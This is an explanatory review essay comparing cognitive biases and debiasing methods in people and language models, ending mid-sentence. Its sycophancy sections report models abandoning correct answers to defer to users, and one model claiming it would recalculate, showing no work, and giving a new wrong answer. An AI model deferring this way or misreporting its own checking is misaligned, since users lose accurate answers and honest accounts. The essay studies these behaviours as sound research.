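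The study covers no more than about 3,400 tokens of reasoning per answer, and none of its models was among the strongest by late 2026. Its measure of bias counts a shift in either direction, which may be unfair to some models. Kraishan suggests that the reversed loss aversion might come from models choosing the option with the highest average payoff. If so, part of the measured bias is a defensible way to choose.

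### GPT-5 and the rules of probability

In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) found a much larger advantage for a model over people. They used answers that another team had collected from Americans shortly before the 2020 presidential election. Each person had given 78 probabilities, such as the chance that Joe Biden would win Ohio, or would win both Ohio and Missouri. Imannezhad and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-5 in a separate session for each of 553 people, telling it to answer as someone of that person's age, sex, education and home state.

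People committed the conjunction fallacy in 58.5 percent of the relevant judgments, and GPT-5 in 18.8 percent. The rates for the disjunction fallacy, which is judging "A or B" less likely than A alone or B alone, were 57.5 percent for people and 18.7 percent for GPT-5. In more than a third of their conjunction fallacies, people judged the combined event more probable than *both* of its parts. GPT-5 almost never did this.

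People and GPT-5 differed most on a simpler rule, that the chances of Biden and Trump winning a given state should add up to 100 percent. People missed that total by an average of 25 percentage points, even though the two questions appeared in the same block. GPT-5's answers added up to almost exactly 100 percent.

The researchers had made the task harder for GPT-5 in some ways by asking for intuitive first impressions and letting the model keep only its seven most recent answers. To check whether information about the result of the 2020 election had helped, they also asked 100 of the simulated people about unnamed candidates in 2028, and the model committed even fewer fallacies.

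Part of the human disadvantage is probably noise. The count includes any answer that breaks a rule, even by a single point, and people who move a slider 78 times will break many rules by being inconsistent. Imannezhad and colleagues mention steadier answers as one possible reason for GPT-5's result. The Linda problem is also hard because it includes a vivid description that fits the wrong answer, and this task has no such description. The result shows that GPT-5's probabilities are much more coherent than people's, but it is little evidence of how the model responds to a misleading stereotype.

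### Knowing, noticing and overriding in models

The human account predicts much of this pattern. Its first requirement, knowledge, can explain why size helps and why the benefit levels off. Very small models lack many of the facts and rules that the test items require. Once a model has them, adding weights helps little on these items. Knowledge also explains some of the disagreement about anchoring, since a model that has learned the answer does not need to estimate it.

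Findings on framing conflict because models could notice the bias in one study but not in the other. *The Bias is in the Details* gives an example item in which the model chooses between two surgeons, one with an 11 percent mortality rate and the other with an 83 percent success rate. Both frames are in the same prompt, and subtracting 11 from 100 shows that the first surgeon is better, with an 89 percent success rate. Reasoning should help here, and it did. Kraishan gave the two versions of each scenario in separate conversations, so the model could not compare them however much it reasoned. This is equivalent to a between-subjects experiment, in which ability makes little difference to people either. A direct test would put both versions in one conversation and vary the amount of reasoning.

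Extra detail in a prompt may help a model notice what matters, but it can also mislead it. In *The Bias is in the Details*, fuller prompts cut availability errors from 28 to 13 percent. They also raised overattribution, which is blaming people's character for behavior that their circumstances may explain, from 33 to as much as 48 percent. The researchers suspect that the added details drew attention to the misleading parts of the scenario.

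The account is least convincing on overriding. It depends on a slower process that can catch and replace a first answer. Kraishan cites experiments in which a model's written reasoning did not mention the cue that had determined the answer, so a chain of thought may not be such a process, even though it looks like one. Reasoning that leaves out an anchor is unlikely to correct for it. The proposal by Thompson and colleagues may suit models better. Where more capable models are less biased, the improvement may be mostly in the answer they would give without reasoning. Researchers can test this far more easily in models than in people, because they can turn off the reasoning without changing the weights.

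The account does not predict a reversed bias. A person who fails at any of the three steps makes the ordinary human error, whereas Kraishan's models showed the opposite bias on framing. Kraishan tentatively suggests that training on human preferences first weakened the human-like biases of early models and then, as it continued, reversed them. If that is right, further training of the same kind could make the reversed biases larger.

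## Warnings and instructions to ignore a bias

The easiest remedy for a bias is to warn people about it. A warning takes a sentence or two and can be added to almost any task. In Stanovich's terms, it helps people notice that a rule applies. Warnings are also an obvious thing to try on language models, because developers train them to follow instructions. In people, warnings usually do little, and the reasons suggest which biases they might reduce in models.

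### What a warning has to supply

In 1994, the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke listed what people need to correct a judgment influenced by something irrelevant. People must be aware of the bias, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over their answer to make the correction. *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (Wilson, Houston and colleagues, 1996) applied this list to anchoring.

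A warning can supply awareness and direction. It can rarely supply the size, which varies with the person and the question. The library example from the first section shows why this matters. There, the high anchor raised a judge's guess from 850 to 1,100, an increase of 250. A warning that high numbers push estimates up tells the judge to subtract something, but not how much:

- Subtracting 50 gives 1,050, which is still 200 above the unanchored guess.
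- Subtracting 250 gives 850 and removes the bias exactly.
- Subtracting 600 gives 500, which is 350 below the unanchored guess, a larger error than the anchor caused.

A correction in the right direction helps only if it is smaller than twice the bias, which here means less than 500. If a judge would have said 850 with or without the anchor, any correction creates a bias. A judge like this who heeds the warning and subtracts 200 becomes biased in the opposite direction, even though the warning is true of most people.

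### Warnings given to people

Wilson and colleagues tested warnings by asking 408 students how many physicians and surgeons the local phone book listed, a question the students said they knew little about. Except in a control group, students copied down an "ID number" between 1928 and 1935 and said whether the number of physicians was higher or lower. Seven of the groups also read a warning that a number in one's head can influence later answers, and were asked not to let this happen. The warnings varied in timing. One did not say which way the number would shift answers, one gave the wrong direction, and the rest correctly explained that large numbers raise estimates.

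The control group's average estimate was 219. Every group that had seen an ID number gave significantly higher estimates, and the final estimates of the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly. Students who learned the correct direction before comparing the two numbers still gave average estimates between 487 and 539.

The warnings did have some influence. Students who read that large numbers *lower* estimates averaged 641, significantly more than those who knew the true direction. Another group averaged 745 before reading the warning and, when allowed to revise their estimates, lowered them significantly but not far enough. Warnings left much of the bias in place, but the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit because each group had only about 45 students and their answers varied widely.

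The students corrected too little partly because they doubted they needed to correct at all. On average, they rated the number's influence on their own answer at 5.23 on a nine-point scale where 5 meant no effect. Those who reported no effect still gave answers averaging 365. Different warnings changed how susceptible students thought other people were, but not how susceptible they thought they were. In a smaller experiment with 58 students, offering a dinner for two for the most accurate answer did not reduce anchoring either.

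People can also correct too much. Wilson and colleagues cite research on priming, in which people read words for a personality trait and then give their impression of a stranger. When experimenters remind them of the earlier words, they often adjust too far and rate the stranger as having less of the trait. The suggested explanation is that people expect words to affect their impressions but do not expect an arbitrary number to affect an estimate. If so, the size of a correction depends on people's beliefs about the bias, and those beliefs may have little to do with its actual size.

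Fischhoff (1976), in *The Perceived Informativeness of Factual Information*, tested a much fuller warning about hindsight bias. The 109 participants saw 27 two-option questions with the correct answers circled and stated the probabilities they would have given if they had not known the answers. People who did not know the answers had given the correct options an average probability of 53 percent. Participants who knew the answers thought they would have given 62 percent. The figure was also 62 percent for a group asked to work as hard as possible, and 63 percent for a group that read the warning.

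This warning came close to meeting all of Wilson and Brekke's conditions. It described the bias and its direction, suggested thinking about how the wrong answer might have seemed right, and cautioned against overcorrecting. It also included a numerical example, in which people who knew the answer claimed they would have given it a 60 percent chance of being right, when others had given it 50 percent. That 10-point difference was about the average bias in the experiment.

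But an average is a poor guide to any one question. One question in an earlier experiment in the series was whether Aladdin was Persian or Chinese. People who did not know the answer gave "Chinese", the correct option, a probability of 13 percent. People who knew it thought they would have given it 32 percent, so subtracting 10 points would have removed only about half of the error. Another question was how many dwarfs are in the story of Snow White. People already gave the correct answer 99 percent without being told it, so subtracting 10 points would have made their answers worse.

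Fischhoff suspected that the deeper problem was that people fit a new fact into everything else they know as soon as they hear it, and cannot easily undo this. Courts face the same problem when they tell jurors to disregard something. The essay *Hindsight bias* describes an experiment in which people judged whether a city was negligent for not taking precautions against a flood. Of those who did not know whether a flood had happened, 76 percent thought precautions unnecessary, while 57 percent of those who knew that it had happened found the city negligent. Explicitly telling people who knew about the flood to avoid hindsight bias lowered the share who found negligence only to 56 percent.

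Explaining a bias does sometimes work. Fischhoff describes a study in which people received false feedback on how well they could tell genuine suicide notes from fake ones. Many still believed the feedback after the researchers told them it was false. The belief largely disappeared when the researchers also explained why such impressions persist and how to weaken them. The explanation concerned a single belief that people knew came from a false source, so they could reject the belief without estimating how much it had influenced them.

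### Early tests on language models

In 2024, Sumita and colleagues borrowed two methods from research on online workers, each a one-sentence prompt. AwaRe, short for "awareness reminder", names a bias and asks the model to be aware of it while answering. SoPro, short for "social projection", asks for the answer that the model expects most people to give, without a warning. The models had to pick the better of two answers to the same question.

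AwaRe most clearly reduced the bandwagon effect, the tendency to favor whatever the majority prefers. The prompt stated that 80 percent of people preferred one of the answers. The researchers ran each pair of answers twice, naming a different favorite each time, and counted how often the model chose the favorite both times. AwaRe cut this rate from 52 to 26 percent for GPT-3.5 and from 21 to 14 percent for GPT-4. With a prompt that asked for reasons, the rates were higher, at 37 and about 17 percent.

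SoPro raised the same rates to 96 and 26 percent. GPT-3.5 followed the instruction, but the instruction made the biasing sentence relevant, since a model that has to predict the majority's answer should use a statement about what the majority thinks.

Sumita and colleagues conclude that AwaRe mitigates the six biases they tested, but their figures support this mainly for the bandwagon effect. The share of pairs in which the model chose by position barely changed, from 24.2 to 23.6 percent for GPT-3.5 and from 15.2 to 15.3 percent for GPT-4. GPT-3.5's preference for longer answers grew slightly, while GPT-4's disappeared.

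A hint can also be a solved example. In *A Peek into Token Bias*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) show GPT-4 solving a new conjunction fallacy problem after seeing the Linda problem as an example. When they changed the example to be about someone called Bob, with the same logic, GPT-4 got the new problem wrong. This is a single illustration, but it fits the paper's broader finding that most models of the time relied heavily on familiar wording. If a hint works only when it contains the name Linda, the model has recognized a famous puzzle rather than applied the rule.

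Jiang and colleagues also doubt that prompts tailored to a particular fallacy are practical for ordinary users, because biases in everyday questions are rarely obvious. To warn a model about the conjunction fallacy, a user must first notice that the question could lead to it.

### Different instructions for different biases

In a broader test reported in *CogBias* (April 2026), Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B a different instruction for each family of biases. The table shows the average change in percentage points, where positive numbers mean less bias.

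| Task | Instruction, in brief | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments that test 30 biases, including anchoring | Think carefully and use only objective facts | −4.4 in accuracy |
| Choosing the better of two answers | The order is random and irrelevant, so do not let it influence you | −1.1 in accuracy, −0.9 in independence from position |
| Ambiguous questions about social groups | Use only the given facts, avoid stereotypes, and say "unknown" if unsure | +5.9 in accuracy |
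| Opinion questions | The options are in random order | +40.5 in independence from position |

The large gain on opinion questions may not come from the instruction alone. In the example Huang and colleagues print, the version with the instruction also lists the options in a different order. The question is about future living standards, and "get better" moves from first place to last. A model that chooses "get better" because of its meaning would pick the first option in the original version and the last in the other, even without the instruction. To isolate the effect of the instruction, the researchers would need to shuffle the options in both versions.

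The instruction for the judgment items did not name any bias, so it resembles a request to think harder more than a warning. Its effect also varied widely across biases, which the average does not show. The next table lists the five biases on which accuracy rose most and the five on which it fell most, averaged over the three models.

| Bias | Meaning | Accuracy without instruction (%) | With instruction (%) |
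|---|---|---|---|
| Illusion of control | Overestimating one's influence on events | 16.5 | 24.2 |
| In-group bias | Favoring one's own group | 44.7 | 51.7 |
| Framing effect | Choosing differently when the wording changes | 17.7 | 24.3 |
| Risk compensation | Taking more risks when better protected | 35.6 | 41.4 |
| Fundamental attribution error | Blaming character for what circumstances may explain | 55.5 | 60.1 |
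| Negativity bias | Giving bad news too much weight | 30.8 | 19.2 |
| Halo effect | Letting one good quality color the rest | 57.9 | 44.6 |
| Mental accounting | Treating money differently depending on its source or label | 33.4 | 16.8 |
| Disposition effect | Selling winning investments too early and keeping losing ones too long | 82.4 | 62.8 |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Giving too much weight to immediate rewards | 42.8 | 21.8 |

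These drops may overstate the harm. The study counts an answer as accurate if it matches the model's answer to the same item without the biasing detail. If the models answered that version without the instruction, an instruction that made all their answers more cautious would reduce matches even if the biasing detail had no more influence than before. Giving the instruction with both versions of each item would show whether this happened.

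The result for comparing two answers is easier to interpret. The instruction told the models to disregard the order of the answers, but order affected their choices as much as it had without the instruction. Sumita and colleagues had found the same with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both studies used the same collection of comparisons, so the finding covers five models but only one kind of task. Huang and colleagues recommend instructions for the social and opinion questions, and steering for the rest.

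### Telling a model to ignore the outcome

An-Sheng Jhang's *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, from November 2026, includes a hindsight experiment on much newer models, using 90 everyday situations with two possible outcomes each. In one conversation, a model was given only the situation and estimated the probability of an outcome. In another, it was told that the outcome had happened and had to reconstruct the prediction it would have made beforehand. Some of the hindsight prompts also told it to set the outcome aside and judge from the situation alone. Ordinary hindsight bias would make the reconstructed probability higher than the original.

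With the instruction, the reconstructed probabilities were slightly lower on average in all four set-ups Jhang tested for this (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Gemini 3.8 Flash at low and high effort). Allowing for chance, the differences were at least 0.3 points for Gemini at low effort and at least 2.4 points at high effort, with the other two models in between. By comparison, the estimates of Fischhoff's warned participants were about 10 points too high, though on a different task.

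The instruction seems to account for only part of this reversal. Jhang confirmed that removing it raised the reconstructed probabilities in two set-ups, by 3.9 points for Sonnet and 0.9 points for Gemini at high effort. For Gemini, this increase is smaller than the reversal, so its answers would have been too low on average even without the instruction. Telling Gemini to ignore the outcome moved its answers further from its original predictions. This is like warning the judge in the library example whom the anchor had not affected. The models may also have seen the situations in training, since the situations come from a public collection, and the wording of the question may have lowered the models' answers.

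### Where models comply more readily than people

Instructions to ignore an anchor seem to fail with language models as they do with people. Jhang cites Lou and Sun (2026), who found that stronger GPT models remained anchored despite such instructions. Warnings about order in comparisons also failed, as one would expect from human research. But that research would not have led us to expect AwaRe to reduce the bandwagon effect as much as it did, or models to reconstruct their predictions without ordinary hindsight bias.

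Models may comply most readily with an instruction to ignore a bias when they do not have to work out how much to correct. A model can disregard a sentence about what 80 percent of people prefer, or answer "unknown" when the facts do not settle a question. But to correct an anchored estimate, it must adjust by an unknown amount. When a model compares two answers, knowing that their order is irrelevant does not help it tell which is better, so it may still fall back on position when the two are close. This explanation fits the results above, but none of the studies tested it. A test could use the same misleading number in two tasks, one that a model can answer correctly by disregarding the number and one that requires an estimate.

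People might do equally well on such tasks. The experiments on people described here mostly asked for estimates or reconstructed beliefs, so participants had to judge how much to correct. If they had been allowed to answer "unknown", they might have done so as readily as the models did. Part of the apparent difference between people and models may therefore come from the tasks they were given.

Most of Wilson and colleagues' students thought the warning did not apply to them, which limited any overcorrection as well as any benefit. A model that acts on every warning will also act on a mistaken one. If a model shows the reversed framing effects that Kraishan found, for example, a warning written for people would push its answers the wrong way. Running a paired test on the particular model before writing the warning would show which way its answers shift. Another problem with instructions to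 ignore a person's race or gender, or a user's opinion, is that the model has already read the information.

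## Considering the opposite

Considering the opposite means asking someone for reasons why their first judgment might be wrong. This brings neglected evidence to mind, so they can reach a better answer without deliberately correcting for a bias. With a warning, they would have to guess how much to correct. In people, the technique has reduced anchoring and overconfidence where warnings did not. It is just as easy to try on a language model, but the model may treat the request as a sign that the user disagrees.

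### Contrary reasons in people

Suppose someone asks people whether the average German car costs more or less than 40,000 marks. According to Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, people check whether 40,000 could be right, which makes them think of facts that fit, such as the price of a Mercedes. They still have these facts in mind when they make their own estimate, so it ends up close to 40,000. Asking them why 40,000 might be too high should also bring cheaper cars to mind.

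Overconfidence may have a similar cause, since people who lean toward an answer may mostly recall evidence for it. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, tested this with two-option questions, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. In their first experiment, 68 people answered ten questions normally and another ten after writing down every reason they could find for and against each option. They were overconfident when they answered normally, but after listing reasons they were overconfident mainly when they put their certainty at 90 percent or more.

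In the second experiment, 200 people answered 30 questions normally, then answered 30 more and gave one reason for their choice, one reason against it, or one of each. Only giving a reason against significantly improved the match between confidence and accuracy. Giving a supporting reason also took effort but made no difference, presumably because people already had such reasons in mind. Giving one of each helped only slightly, and the contrary reasons in that group often just qualified the supporting ones. Contrary reasons were hard to think of, and 11 of the 66 people who had to give one each time wrote only or mostly supporting reasons instead.

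In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) compared the method with an instruction to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Considering the opposite reduced bias more in both of their experiments, one on how people evaluate new evidence on social issues and the other on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. A likely reason is that people who think they are already fair see nothing to change when asked to be fair, while a request to consider contrary possibilities gives them something specific to do.

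To test the method on anchoring, Mussweiler and colleagues sent an experimenter with a ten-year-old Opel to 60 car mechanics and dealers, supposedly to ask whether a dent was worth fixing. He told some that he thought the car should sell for 2,800 marks and others that it should sell for 5,000, then asked for their estimates. Before half of the experts answered, he added that a friend thought the figure was too low or too high, and asked them why the figure might be wrong. Experts who gave no reasons estimated 2,520 marks on average after the low figure and 3,563 after the high one. Those who gave reasons averaged 2,783 and 3,130. The anchoring index fell from 0.47 to 0.16.

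This result is hard to interpret because only the experts who gave reasons heard the friend's opinion. Some of them may have moved away from the anchor because a second person disagreed with it. Experts who gave more reasons why the high figure was wrong did tend to give lower estimates, which suggests the reasons had some effect, but this correlation was weak and involved only 15 people.

In a second experiment, without the friend, the researchers gave 31 students anchors of 20 or 80 percent, which they described as random, before the students estimated probabilities such as Chancellor Helmut Kohl's chance of winning the next German election. Some students first listed three reasons why he would win, and others listed three reasons why he would not. Reasons for a win raised the estimates and reasons against it lowered them, whichever anchor the students had seen. The gap between the high-anchor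 and low-anchor estimates did not shrink significantly. This suggests that contrary reasons offset anchoring rather than remove it, and that they help when they move the estimate away from the anchor. Mussweiler and colleagues acknowledge that such reasons can also distort a judgment that was already accurate.

### When people look for too many reasons

Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, found that listing many contrary reasons worked less well against hindsight bias than listing a few. In their second experiment, 79 students read about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Most were also told who had won, and the stated winner varied between students. Some of these students listed either two or ten ways the other side could have won. Everyone who had been told the winner then estimated the chance they would have given that side if they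 had not known the outcome.

| What students learned and did | Average probability for the reported winner (%) |
|---|---|
| No outcome | 48 |
| Outcome, no list | 58 |
| Outcome, asked for two ways the other side could have won | 54 |
| Outcome, asked for ten ways | 68 |

Asking for ten ways made the bias significantly worse, while asking for two did not reduce it significantly. The students asked for ten listed almost nine on average, so they had far more contrary material than those asked for two. They also found the task much harder, rating its difficulty at a median of 6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3 for the students who listed two. Sanna and colleagues think people treat this difficulty as evidence that another outcome was unlikely.

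Two later studies support this explanation. In *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias*, people who contracted their brow muscles while thinking about other outcomes showed the same backfire effect. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, people listed 12 ways that a football game or an election might have turned out differently. Their bias grew unless they blamed the difficulty of listing them on their own lack of knowledge.

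Thinking of contrary reasons can help even when it is difficult. Koriat and colleagues' participants found it hard to think of even one, and their confidence still became more accurate. It is therefore safest to ask people for one or two reasons, but how many are too many probably depends on the topic and on what the person knows.

### The prompt "Could you be wrong?"

In *Could you be wrong* (July 2025), the psychologist Thomas Hills proposed following a model's answer with the question in the title. He argued that models have absorbed counterarguments and contrary evidence in training but often leave them out unless a prompt asks for them. He gave three demonstrations with ChatGPT-4o:

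- Asked to assign words to Sara or John, the model gave "home" and "children" to Sara and "salary" and "office" to John. After the follow-up question, it pointed out that it had relied on gender stereotypes.
- Asked a multiple-choice question about a disease of a made-up organ, it picked a specific answer, although "I don't know" was an option. After the follow-up, it noted that the disease appeared to be fictional.
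- Asked about the claim that too much choice makes people less likely to choose or less satisfied, it explained the effect and the evidence for it. Only after the follow-up did it mention the controversy. An analysis of 50 experiments had found an average effect of almost zero.

Hills ran each demonstration more than ten times with similar results, and got comparable results with three other models. The demonstrations show that a model can produce relevant criticism that its first answer left out, but not that the question makes answers more accurate. All three first answers had a flaw that Hills knew about, so the demonstrations could not test whether the question leads a model to abandon a sound answer. Hills also did not score revised answers. In the word task, the model offered to revise its list but didn't.

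The study also had no control prompt, such as "Tell me more." The word task allowed no extra text in the first answer, so almost any follow-up would have given the model its first chance to mention stereotypes. A model's admission that it could be wrong would be true of nearly any answer, and it doesn't show that the model's explanation of its own bias is accurate.

### Answers corrected and answers abandoned

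A test of self-critique has to count both the wrong answers a model corrects and the right answers it abandons. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) calls abandoning a right answer "unsupported yielding" when the user has given no new information, and correcting a wrong answer "rational updating" when the change follows relevant evidence. Unsupported yielding is a form of sycophancy, the tendency of models to go along with the user.

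*Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) measured both kinds of change in four small open models. Each model answered a multiple-choice exam or school science question. A user message then expressed doubt about the answer and asked whether the model was sure, without giving a reason. The model wrote a reply of limited length before choosing again. The table shows some of the results.

| Model and questions | Reply limit (tokens) | Right answers abandoned (%) | Wrong answers corrected (%) | Change in accuracy (points) |
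|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, exam | 96 | 8.4 | 12.3 | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, exam | 1,024 | 13.6 | 43.2 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, exam | 96 | 13.0 | 21.8 | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, exam | 1,024 | 12.6 | 43.1 | +3.8 |
| OLMo-2 7B, exam | 1,024 | 19.7 | 33.7 | +2.2 |
| OLMo-2 7B, science | 1,024 | 12.8 | 36.8 | −1.2 |

The longer limit mainly increased corrections. The changes for OLMo-2 and for Qwen3-4B at the short limit were small enough to be chance. Whether a challenge helps also depends on how often the model was right to begin with:

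change in accuracy = (share wrong at first × correction rate) − (share right at first × abandonment rate)

Qwen3-4B, with the longer limit, answered 660 of 1,000 exam questions correctly at first. It then abandoned 13.6 percent of those, or about 90, and corrected 43.2 percent of the other 340, or about 147. The net gain was 57 questions. Setting the change to zero gives the break-even accuracy:

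break-even accuracy = correction rate ÷ (correction rate + abandonment rate)

On these questions, the challenge would have made Qwen3-4B less accurate if the model had started above 76 percent accuracy with the same correction and abandonment rates. A model that is right 90 percent of the time gains accuracy only if it corrects wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which it abandons right ones. Routine self-critique is therefore riskier for a model that already does well.

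Lee's gains may come from room to reason rather than from doubt. The models chose their first answers without any reasoning, and Lee included no condition in which they only reasoned and answered again. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tested models on short factual questions and did include neutral follow-ups. Doubting an answer without offering another made models abandon right answers but corrected almost no wrong ones. Qwen2.5-7B kept 81 wrong answers after one neutral request to answer again. Further requests corrected two of them and a fresh conversation corrected none, while supplying the right answer corrected 75 to 95 percent.

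Tran's questions were factual, so the model had less to reconsider. More reasoning can solve an exam problem, but it cannot supply a fact that the model never learned. Tran's neutral requests also asked for brief answers. Koriat and colleagues also used factual questions, and the main improvement was in how well people's confidence matched their accuracy, while the number of correct answers changed little. That benefit is hard to detect in a model such as Qwen2.5-7B, whose stated confidence fell as the conversation went on even when its accuracy stayed the same or rose. A researcher who asks such a model for contrary reasons would need to compare the result with that of an equally long neutral follow-up.

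Results on questions with checkable answers may also be weak evidence about anchoring, where the model often cannot work out the right figure. Huang, Bie and colleagues found no remedy that removed anchoring. Letting the model reason helped most, but Kraishan later found no benefit from longer reasoning.

### Arguments against a correct answer

A devil's-advocate prompt makes a model argue for another answer, which goes further than asking whether it is sure. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to such arguments. A model first wrote an argument for a wrong option on an exam question. In a separate conversation, the same model answered the question and, if it was right, read the argument and answered again. The prompt introduced the argument as support for another choice, and no user said that the model was wrong.

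With extended reasoning switched off, the seven models abandoned between 17.5 and 97.3 percent of their right answers. GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4 percent. At that rate, a model that was right 90 percent of the time would lose 21 percentage points of accuracy and could regain at most 10 by correcting every wrong answer. The experiment is harsher than ordinary self-critique, because the researchers chose which wrong option to use and challenged only right answers. It still shows that writing a persuasive counterargument and rejecting it are separate abilities.

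Sanna and colleagues found that people asked for too many contrary reasons cling to their first judgment, an effect they attribute to a feeling of effort. This backfire need not occur in language models, which have no known equivalent of that feeling and can usually write ten counterarguments as fluently as two. But the feeling is also a useful signal, since a person who struggles to argue against a correct answer may rightly conclude that there is little to say against it. Without that signal, a model asked for too many contrary reasons might abandon a good judgment.

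The nearest evidence on this is Nikeghbal and colleagues' comparison of argument lengths. Lengthening the argument from one sentence to ten raised the abandonment rate by about 10 points in two smaller Qwen models. In the three most stable models, the rate fell by 3 or 4 points, which could be chance. But length is only a rough measure of the number of reasons. A direct test would have a model give either two or ten reasons against its own answer, and would include cases where its first answer was right and cases where it was wrong.

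### Reconsideration or deference

When a user asks "Are you sure?", the question suggests that something is wrong. A model that changes its answer may have checked its work or may only be deferring to the user. People can defer too, as the friend's opinion in the car experiment suggests. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) separated checking from deference by replaying conversations with and without the user's challenge, keeping the request to answer again in both versions. They tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

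On arithmetic problems, two Anthropic models responded to challenges in nearly opposite ways. Without a challenge, 15 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies included written calculations. Under four of the six polite challenges, the share rose to between 70 and 91 percent, and at least 84 percent of the replies with calculations ended on the correct side. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly deferred to the user. When the user expressed the opposite view fairly confidently, it abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones, and 98 percent of its replies without written calculations switched sides. In one example, it said it would recalculate, showed no calculation and gave a new wrong value. Counting changed answers would not show whether a model had checked its work or deferred.

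How the user expresses doubt also matters. On moral questions, GPT-5 mini switched its verdict 38 percentage points more often than in the control when the user stated the opposite verdict, but 5 points more often when the user expressed mild doubt without stating a verdict. For Haiku 4.5, mild doubt had the larger effect, 22 points compared with 13. A model that keeps its answer when a user disagrees may therefore still change it when asked "Could you be wrong?"

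Lee also tried instructing Qwen3-4B to keep its answer unless it found a reason to change it. With short replies, the instruction did not measurably change how many right answers the model abandoned or how many wrong ones it corrected.

Making the answer appear to come from another source may work better. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong claim in a model's reasoning and asked the model to check it. In some versions, they also repeated the claim as a message from a user, the output of a tool or an entry in the system's memory. On math problems, Llama-3.3-70B never explicitly rejected the claim when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning. It rejected the claim 60 percent of the time when it also came from a user and 87 percent when it also came from memory. Claude Sonnet 4's rejection rate rose from 53 to 93 percent when the claim also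 came from a user. Each figure comes from only 30 problems, and the researchers counted explicit rejections rather than correct final answers, although models often reached the right answer without mentioning the error.

Similarly, in the experiment by Nikeghbal and colleagues, models abandoned right answers more often, by 7 points on average, when told that they had written the argument for the wrong option themselves. Models seem to trust text more when it is attributed to them, which is a reason to present a draft as someone else's work when asking a model to criticize it.

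Another way to avoid deference is to ask for contrary reasons before the model answers, when the user has nothing to disagree with yet. Koriat and colleagues had people give one reason for each side, either before or after they answered, and neither order significantly improved their confidence judgments. The order could matter a great deal for a model. If asking for contrary reasons changes many answers when the request comes after the first answer but few when it comes before, the apparent disagreement probably caused more of the changes than the reasons did.

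## The bias blind spot and self-detection in models

Most people believe they are less biased than others. This belief interferes with debiasing, as it did when students thought Wilson and colleagues' warning about anchoring did not apply to them. A language model could have a similar problem if it can describe a bias and recognize it in someone else's answer but misses it in its own. Many debiasing prompts ask a model to find its own bias, which is the task models do worst.

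### The blind spot in people

*The bias blind spot* (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002) reports three surveys in which respondents rated themselves as less subject to various biases than the average American, their seminar classmates, or fellow airport travelers. In a second study, people who had rated themselves as better than average read how this tendency could have affected their ratings, and still insisted that the ratings were accurate and objective. In a third study, people called a peer's self-serving explanation of a test result biased, but not their own similar explanation.

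The researchers argue that people judge themselves by introspection and others by behavior. People who look for biased thoughts or motives in themselves usually find none, because an anchored estimate feels like any other estimate. They can't observe other people's thoughts, so they judge others by how people generally act. When Emily Pronin and Matthew Kugler asked participants in 2007 how they had made their ratings, the participants reported relying more on introspection when judging themselves and more on general behavior when judging others.

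West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) extended research on the blind spot to biases such as base-rate neglect, and also tested whether participants showed those biases. People with higher cognitive ability were generally no less biased, and their blind spots were slightly larger. Scopelliti and colleagues (2015) built a 14-item scale to measure the blind spot and found that people who scored high on it benefited less from training against a different bias, perhaps because they thought the training was meant for others.

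The cause is less certain than the effect. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, tested three explanations on 1,057 people:

- **People who claim to be less biased may be right.** In one experiment, 404 people rated their own susceptibility to six biases and took tests of all six. A larger blind spot went with less actual bias for only one of them, the halo effect.
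- **People may introspect too much about themselves.** Participants reported relying on general behavior more than on introspection even when they judged themselves. The measure of introspection explained only about 1 percent of the differences in blind spots.
- **The questions may produce the effect.** Researchers first tell participants that people show a certain bias, then ask about the average respondent. A high rating may just repeat what the researchers said, which implies nothing about the participant in particular.

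Mandel and colleagues favor the last explanation. As it predicts, ratings of others varied less than self-ratings and were more often above the middle of the scale. But the second pattern nearly restates the blind spot, and the experiments had no group that gave ratings without first reading about the bias. The explanation also fits poorly with the third study by Pronin and colleagues, in which people compared themselves with a particular peer. Still, the doubt is a reason not to rely on asking models how biased they are. It is more informative to test whether a model judges the same answer differently when the answer is its own.

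### Describing a bias and finding it elsewhere

Models are good at describing biases in general. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) showed a model 30 sample applications for each of three tasks (hiring, loans and university admissions). They asked it to suggest features that might sway another model's decisions, without showing it those decisions. Its suggestions included gender, ethnicity and the formality of the writing, and later tests confirmed that each of these swayed some models.

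Knowing about bias does not make a model unbiased. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can pass direct tests of social bias and still show subtler biases, much like people who believe in equality. A model's opinion about who is biased can itself be biased. In *What social stratifications in bias blind spot can tell us* (Bentley, Evans and Naughtin, 2025), models and people rated how biased different social groups are. Both rated groups with less education, money and status as more biased, and the gap was larger in the models' ratings.

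Models also correct other people's errors more readily than their own, as *The Self-Correction Illusion* showed. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, measured the gap by planting identical errors in two places. In one version, the user's message asked what 1 + 1 is and claimed that the answer was 3. In the other, the same claim appeared in the model's own reply. In Tsui's example, the model corrected the user but left its own "3" alone. Tsui measured the difference as follows:

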